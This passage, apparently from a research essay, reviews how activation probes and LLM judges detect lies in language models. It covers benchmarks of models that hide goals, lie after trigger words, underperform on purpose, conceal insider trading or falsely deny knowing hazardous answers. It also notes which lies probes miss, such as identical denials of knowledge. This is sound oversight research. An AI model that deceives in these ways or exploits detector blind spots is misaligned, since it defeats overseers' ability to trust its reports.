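The same picture helps explain a related experiment in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), which measured how far the probe moved when the definition of truth changed. The researchers first trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. One group was the invented statements, and another was statements about famous fictional things, such as "The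 city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

Relabelling the invented statements changed how the probe classified about 5% of test statements on cities, 12% on medicines and 41% on the meanings of words. Relabelling the fictional statements changed less than 10% in every subject. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears many times in a model's training data, and the model represents it in a stable way, whereas an invented city resembles a fact that the model has failed to learn.

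They also found that activations for the fictional statements were much farther from those for the true statements than activations for the invented statements were. This distance alone would make the probe turn less.

| Position of the "neither" statements | Original weights | Weights after relabelling | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (1, −⅓) | (1, ⅓) | 0.80 |

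The probe has to turn through a right angle to put the group on the other side of the boundary when the group is close, but only slightly when it is far away. The true and false statements stay in the same places either way, so a large turn doesn't necessarily mean that the model's representation of truth is fragile. The 41% for word meanings probably does indicate a weak signal, because true and false statements were also closest together there.

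These results therefore require one truth signal and something extra, most likely a signal for whether the model recognises what a sentence is about, rather than several kinds of truth. In fiction, truth again depends on standpoint. Ying and colleagues labelled "Peter Pan can fly" as true, whereas Dies and colleagues labelled statements about Bikini Bottom's location as neither true nor false. Both choices are sensible, because a probe for truth in the story serves a different purpose from a probe for truth in the real world.

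### When the facts are known and the sentence is still neither

Some sentences seem to be neither true nor false even when all the facts are known. Suppose five patients take a drug and three improve. Neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. Linguists call this a truth-value gap. On a standard account, "the patients improved" is true if all of them improved, false if none did, and neither if only some did. Adding "all" closes the gap, since "all the patients improved" is false in this case.

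Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, built 1,000 test items of this kind from 100 scenarios and gave them to seven older open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Neither". They were almost perfect on sentences with "all" and "not all". But with mixed groups, they answered "Neither" to both the plain sentence and its negation in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model did so in 15%. Four of the seven models most often called both sentences false.

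The models answered "Neither" to 40% of the plain sentences but only 8% of the negated ones, and they called 84% of the negated ones false. Like people, they were also more willing to accept the plain sentence as true when it fitted all but one member of the group.

Explaining the rule had erratic effects. Yi-1.5 identified the gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, while Llama-3.1-8B called both sentences false in 99%, up from 54%. Asking the models to reason step by step made them worse. When they called the plain sentence false, they restated it in 92% of their explanations with a word such as "all", which removes the gap.

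Nakshbandi and colleagues regard this as a bias towards two truth values, which may be a little harsh. Someone could reasonably hold that "the patients improved" means that all of them did and "the patients didn't improve" means that none did. If only some improved, both sentences are then false and there is no gap to recognise. In an earlier experiment that allowed only acceptance or rejection, 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences. But other research has found that adults with a third option often choose it, and these models had one.

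The study examined answers rather than activations, so it doesn't show whether the models represent the gap internally. A probe trained on clear cases could help settle this. If a model has one truth signal with a middle value, both sentences about the patients should score about halfway between clear truths and clear falsehoods. If the model treats both sentences as false, both should score low. CCS would be a poor choice for this test because its loss penalises both results.

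Detecting a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false would require a different test. Researchers could train a probe to pick out sentences about mixed groups, then try it on borderline cases, such as calling a man bald when he has lost half his hair. If the signal exists, the probe should respond to these cases but not to statements about the city of Staakess, where the model only lacks information.

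## What a lie detector has to track, and what separation costs it

The truth of a statement has no bearing on whether it is a lie. Suppose Marta thinks a meeting is on Tuesday but tells a rival it is on Monday so that he will miss it. Unknown to her, the organiser has just moved it to Monday. What she says is true, but she has still lied, because she believed it was false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept this for language models. Their detectors target "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, and the researchers note that such a statement can happen to be true.

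### One attitude to many kinds of truth

A lie detector therefore doesn't have to find what makes beliefs true. Suppose strong pluralists are right, and beliefs about melting points are true by matching the world while beliefs about speeding are true by fitting the law. Someone who believes that gold melts at 1,064°C and that speeding is illegal, but denies both, has told two lies in the same sense. The detector has to establish only that she believes each claim. Whether she is accurate depends on what would make the beliefs true, or correct by the standard for their subject.

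Belief can be a single attitude even if there are several ways of being true. A pluralist might object that to believe something is to take it to be true, so several ways of being true would bring several ways of taking something to be true. But people rarely have a view about how their beliefs are true. Someone can think a joke is feeble, and lie about it to the comedian, without wondering whether comic truth is superassertibility. Beliefs about different subjects also work together, as in the argument about Ada's broken promise, and it is hard to see how they could if they were different attitudes. Deflationists need even less argument to treat belief as a single attitude, because on their view taking "speeding is illegal" to be true is just believing that speeding is illegal.

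Philosophers who deny that moral sentences state anything pose more of a problem. If "stealing is wrong" only expresses disapproval, a person who says it insincerely is faking disapproval, and a detector would have to track disapproval as well as belief. That would be a good reason for a separate detector, but pluralists can't use it, because they think that moral claims are true in their own way and that people believe them.

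So honesty needs one attitude, but a model may still encode that attitude piecemeal. Smith and colleagues identify beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, so they don't require each belief to have its own internal representation. Their analogy is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one results from a fresh search through the possible moves. A model's beliefs could likewise be real patterns in its behaviour with no common cause inside it. Honesty would still be one thing, but there would be no general internal feature for a probe to detect. Experiments with lies are needed to find out whether this is the case.

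### How to tell that a model is lying

Those experiments need replies that researchers can confidently label as lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that such replies are hard to get. Some deceptive behaviour is little more than a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without considering what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing something similar. The model may not even believe its answers are wrong, since training could have taught it that the right answer depends on the user's name.

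Role-play, as in the experiments with personas, adds to the doubt about whether a model is lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. The model told the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was most likely to have written prompts like this one, it often named AI safety researchers, so it may have treated the scenario as one in which nobody was being deceived.

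A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. But Gemini almost always dropped the roles from scenarios like the secret service one when told to stop role-playing. If the prompt convinced Gemini that it was Qwen, Gemini was making an honest mistake when it said "I am Qwen".

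They examine several ways round these problems and find them all incomplete. Researchers can rely on the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but they will then label as honest any lie that the reasoning doesn't mention. They can train a belief into a model and have it deny the belief, but they still have to check that the training worked. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that Alan Cooney and colleagues found that many existing models trained to lie do not hold the beliefs they deny, so a detector that doesn't flag these denials as lies may be right.

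Hollinsworth and colleagues instead look for statements the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising but point out that role-play and changes of belief are problems for it too. They are more hopeful about models that act as agents, because a model's actions can contradict its words.

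### Transfer between kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a test that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models, divided into seven datasets. In some datasets, a model conceals insider trading, tries to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, or follows an instruction to deceive. In others, it gives a wrong answer to a question about dangerous technology or denies knowing the answer. The last two datasets come from models trained to lie. One kind falsely denies knowing the user's gender, and the other answers falsely when a trigger appears.

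The benchmark's main probe was trained on statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to Al Zami and colleagues, such probes are near chance on most of the seven datasets when the cut-off is set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Their ability to rank deceptive replies above honest ones, measured by AUROC, varies much more between datasets. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC was 1.00 on the model's falsehoods about itself, 0.95 on instructed deception and 0.93 on insider trading, but only 0.41 on wrong answers to dangerous questions and 0.12 on denials of knowledge.

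Al Zami and colleagues also trained probes on one set of Llama's lies at a time. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on new examples from the same set and 0.732 on the other sets. Joint probes, trained on all the sets but one, averaged 0.850 on the set left out. Without the denials of knowledge, the averages on other sets were 0.758 for single-set probes and 0.915 for joint probes. The improvement from joint training suggests that most of these kinds of lie have something in common, but with only six sets, the joint probes may just have trained on something similar to the set left out.

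### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

To test denials of knowledge, the benchmark asks a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model replies "I do not know the answer." This is a lie if the model has answered the question correctly elsewhere, and honest if it hasn't. The published probe had an AUROC of 0.12, which means that it scored the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie in about 88% of pairs. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in a Mistral model, where five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on part of the same dataset, and applied after a follow-up question, reached about 0.95, so the model's activations contained a usable signal.

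The published probe reads layer 20 of Llama. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40, the model's middle layer, and it scored an AUROC of 0.936. But in this dataset 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the probe caught none of the lies.

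To remove this clue, they compared only replies that were exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. They also built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies. They took 60 general questions the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer, and placed the same denials after every question. The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

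| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | Score that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. On Llama, the ordinary probe from the same layer did about as well, at 0.779. The lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' topics. On the models trained to hide the user's gender, the direction scored 0.861 for Llama, slightly more than random directions could explain, and 0.440 for Mistral.

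Al Zami and colleagues also built a role-play direction from activations recorded while each model played deceptive and honest characters. On Llama it ranked the benchmark's lies well, with an average AUROC of 0.899, but among identical denials it did no better than the best random directions. Combining it with the knowledge direction raised the average only to 0.906. When they set cut-offs to flag 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, the role-play direction caught 47% of Llama's lies, the combination 38% and the knowledge direction 21%. None of their detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

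Lies about knowledge, such as "I do not know the answer", may be different because they are about the model's own state. A model could represent whether a claim about chemistry is true in one place and whether it can answer a chemistry question in another. That would be piecemeal encoding, but it wouldn't involve two ways of being true.

### Omission, fabrication and lies nobody asked for

Lies also differ in how they mislead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions to be honest or deceptive, the facts the model stated, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%. A larger Llama model gave similar figures. If lies about each subject had their own signal, the choice of facts should have mattered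 more. But the probes didn't read the last five tokens of each reply, to keep them from learning whether the fact was true. The result therefore concerns the intention to deceive and doesn't show how the model represents truth.

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions and tested them on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. No one kind of training data worked best on every dataset. In an early layer, for example, probes trained on exaggerations were best at detecting lies about being human or an AI, those trained on fabrications were best at detecting wrong answers to dangerous questions, and those trained on omissions were best at detecting denials of knowledge. Probes trained on a mixture of all three were never best. This is some evidence against joint probes, but every training set drew on 1,000 examples, so the mixture contained fewer of each kind,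 and they did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

An omission is also not a lie in the sense used here. A salesman who never mentions a car's faulty brakes can mislead the buyer without asserting anything he disbelieves. A detector that compares assertions with beliefs should not flag him. People may well want to catch him too, but to do that they need to know what he left out. A probe that fails to transfer from fabrications to omissions therefore hasn't failed as a lie detector.

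Researchers mostly train lie detectors on lies they instructed a model to tell. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with spontaneous lies, which Llama-3.1-70B told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception were at best 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. So the two kinds of deception have a lot in common, but instructed lies are worse training data. Probes trained on instructed lies were also bad at telling spontaneous fabrications from omissions, correctly identifying only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

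A detector might not need to read beliefs if the conflict between believing one thing and saying another left its own mark. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for such a mark in GPT-2, a small and very old model. One copy was trained to answer correctly except after a trigger word, when it gave wrong answers. Another was trained only on the wrong answers, so it presumably had no correct belief to contradict. Nyoma measured how much of the variation in the activations lay outside their eight main dimensions. The figure was more than twice as high for the first copy, even though both gave the same wrong answers. However, only the first copy's prompts contained the trigger word, which could have affected the measurement. Later tests on larger models used at most 40 facts each. In one, a probe transferred perfectly from geography to science and history, but every lie used the same role-play template.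 Together, these results are thin evidence for a general mark of conflict.

### Asking the same question after every reply

The best results for a joint probe come from a method that makes different lies more alike. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To about three-quarters of them, they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with either a true or a false reply. Replying "yes" is honest only if the first answer was honest, so the probe can detect a lie on any subject by judging the model's reply to a standard question.

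This may partly solve the problem of piecemeal encoding. Even if a model stores its beliefs about chemistry, the law and its own goals in different ways, it has to draw on the relevant ones to answer such a question. Similarly, Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to assess each ordinary statement made truth probes transfer better.

In nearly all the training examples, the transcript or common knowledge shows whether a reply is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the probes also catch lies that a reader couldn't detect. They used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. In one test, two versions denied having the same goal, which only one of them had, and a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight versions, just over 0.80 for two,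 and 0.63 for the last, which deliberately did badly at mathematics. That version may not have believed it had the goal, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

One version recommended a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When it denied this to those customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials and falsely flagged 2% of honest ones. When it gave the same denial to free-tier customers, the probe flagged only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character it played for free-tier customers didn't believe it had the goal of recommending the provider.

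The probes also did well on lies that researchers had not trained into the models for an experiment. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On 90 questions about these subjects, every type of probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

These results are much better than those on Liars' Bench, but they don't show that lying has a single direction. The probe used for the hidden goals is a small neural network that reads many tokens and six layers, so it can use different signals in different contexts. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each version of the model. Asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" is much simpler and did just as well on the hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The question itself may therefore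 account for much of the probe's performance. Smith and colleagues warn that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, which makes questioning look more effective than it would be against a model determined to deceive.

### What ten separate signals would cost

Suppose there are ten kinds of lie, each with its own signal and its own probe. A lie raises the matching probe's average score by 3 standard deviations and has no effect on the other nine. The scores follow bell curves, the noise is independent across probes, and people will tolerate false alarms on 1% of honest replies.

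If someone always knew which probe to use, they could set its cut-off 2.33 units above the average for honest replies, the point that only 1% of a bell curve exceeds. The probe would then catch

Φ(3 − 2.33) = 75%

of the lies. A single signal shared by all ten kinds would allow the same performance without anyone having to choose.

A simpler plan is to run all ten probes and raise the alarm if any of them fires. With every probe set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance that at least one fires on an honest reply is

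1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

To bring the total back down to 1%, each probe must have a false-alarm rate of

1 − 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.1%

which raises the cut-off to 3.09 units. The matching probe then catches only Φ(3 − 3.09) = 46% of the lies, and lucky alarms from the other nine bring the total to 47%.

A linear joint probe that adds the ten scores does far worse. A lie still raises the total by 3 units, but the noise grows to √10, or 3.16 units. The separation is therefore 0.95, and the probe catches Φ(0.95 − 2.33) = 8% of lies.

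| Detector for ten separate signals | False alarms | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| The right probe every time | 1% | 75% |
| Any of ten probes, each set at 1% | 9.6% | 77% |
| Any of ten probes, each set at 0.1% | 1% | 47% |
| One probe that adds the ten scores | 1% | 8% |

The difference between a 9.6% and a 1% false-alarm rate matters a lot when lies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, ten probes each set to a 1% false-alarm rate would together catch about eight of them and raise roughly 955 false alarms. At 0.1% each, they would catch about five and raise 100 false alarms.

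### Which kind of unity each design assumes

A linear joint probe requires the most unity among lies, because it detects a new kind of lie only if that kind shares a signal with the kinds it was trained on. The improvement on held-out datasets in Liars' Bench suggests that many kinds do. A larger joint detector, such as the neural network that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, can rely on different signals in different contexts. It therefore requires less unity among the lies it was trained on, though it can detect a new kind only if that kind resembles one of them.

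Another design trains a classifier within a small group of dimensions, called a subspace. The direction that marks a lie can then vary within those dimensions, but choosing them is difficult. Moustafa and colleagues tried a two-dimensional subspace based on the work of Bürger and colleagues on negation, and its average AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary probe. Al Zami and colleagues took three dimensions from Llama's role-play. With an existing set of characters, probes limited to these dimensions averaged 0.639 on other datasets, worse than the 0.732 of probes that used every dimension. The average rose to 0.866 after they added ten characters who denied knowledge or spoke candidly about it. Even a well-chosen subspace doesn't show which direction within it will mark a new kind of lie. The word "not" indicates the direction for negated sentences, but an unfamiliar lie may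 contain no such clue.

Engineers could instead train several probes and write a rule for choosing among them. This assumes that lies of each kind share a signal and that the rule can classify a reply by kind before anyone knows whether it is a lie. Herrmann and Levinstein were willing to accept this sort of predictable variation. In the example with ten signals, a rule that picked the right probe for more than about 62% of lies would do better than running all ten probes.

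That may be hard to do with real rules. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for sixteen kinds of deception, such as bluffs, hoaxes and white lies. A standard probe averaged 0.689 on ten datasets, and the single probe that did best on a separate sample averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. They then made a test set for each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should work. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of the 16 sets, but was among the best three in only 8. Azizian and colleagues let a network learn the rule, but this did not help them judge answers on new tasks. Moustafa and colleagues still recommend trying this design for lies, and it makes most sense for a company that knows which kind of lie it is worried about.

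An alarm that sounds when any probe fires requires the fewest assumptions. The signals can be entirely unrelated, and nobody has to recognise the kind of lie, but someone must already have trained a probe that detects it. The false-alarm calculation may be too pessimistic for real probes, because they are not independent. Natarajan and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between the scores of probes in one group of six. Probes that fire on the same honest replies have a lower combined false-alarm rate. Ten identical probes, each with a rate of 1%, would have a combined rate of 1%. But such probes also tend to catch the same lies, so running all of them adds little.

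### Declining to judge and reading the transcript

A detector could also withhold judgement on unfamiliar tasks. It would then need a way to recognise those tasks, but not a signal that works on them. The clusters that Azizian and colleagues saw in models' activations might help it do so, since most tasks were easy to tell apart. But when they made a probe more cautious by using stricter cut-offs, the share of right answers it accepted on new tasks fell by more than half. A detector that withholds judgement on unfamiliar subjects would also leave out many of the claims that people can't check for themselves.

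Another language model can look for lies by reading the transcript, which doesn't require the suspect model to have a unified internal representation of truth. Al Zami and colleagues report that such a judge was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench. A judge that could also read the suspect's written reasoning performed well on models whose beliefs Cooney and colleagues had verified, while detectors based on activations did much worse. But a judge needs either evidence in the text or its own knowledge of the answer. It failed on denials of knowledge, where honest and dishonest replies can be identical.

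A lie detector can use the suspect model's own judgement, since the model has access to more than the transcript. In Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition, the winner among detectors with access to the models' internals scored each suspect model's judgement of its own transcript. The combined directions of Al Zami and colleagues would have come 16th out of 30 on the datasets the team could test. Self-judgement assumes that a model can apply one question, whether it has told the truth, to all its different beliefs. It also assumes that a model willing to lie in its first answer will reveal the lie when asked to judge that answer.
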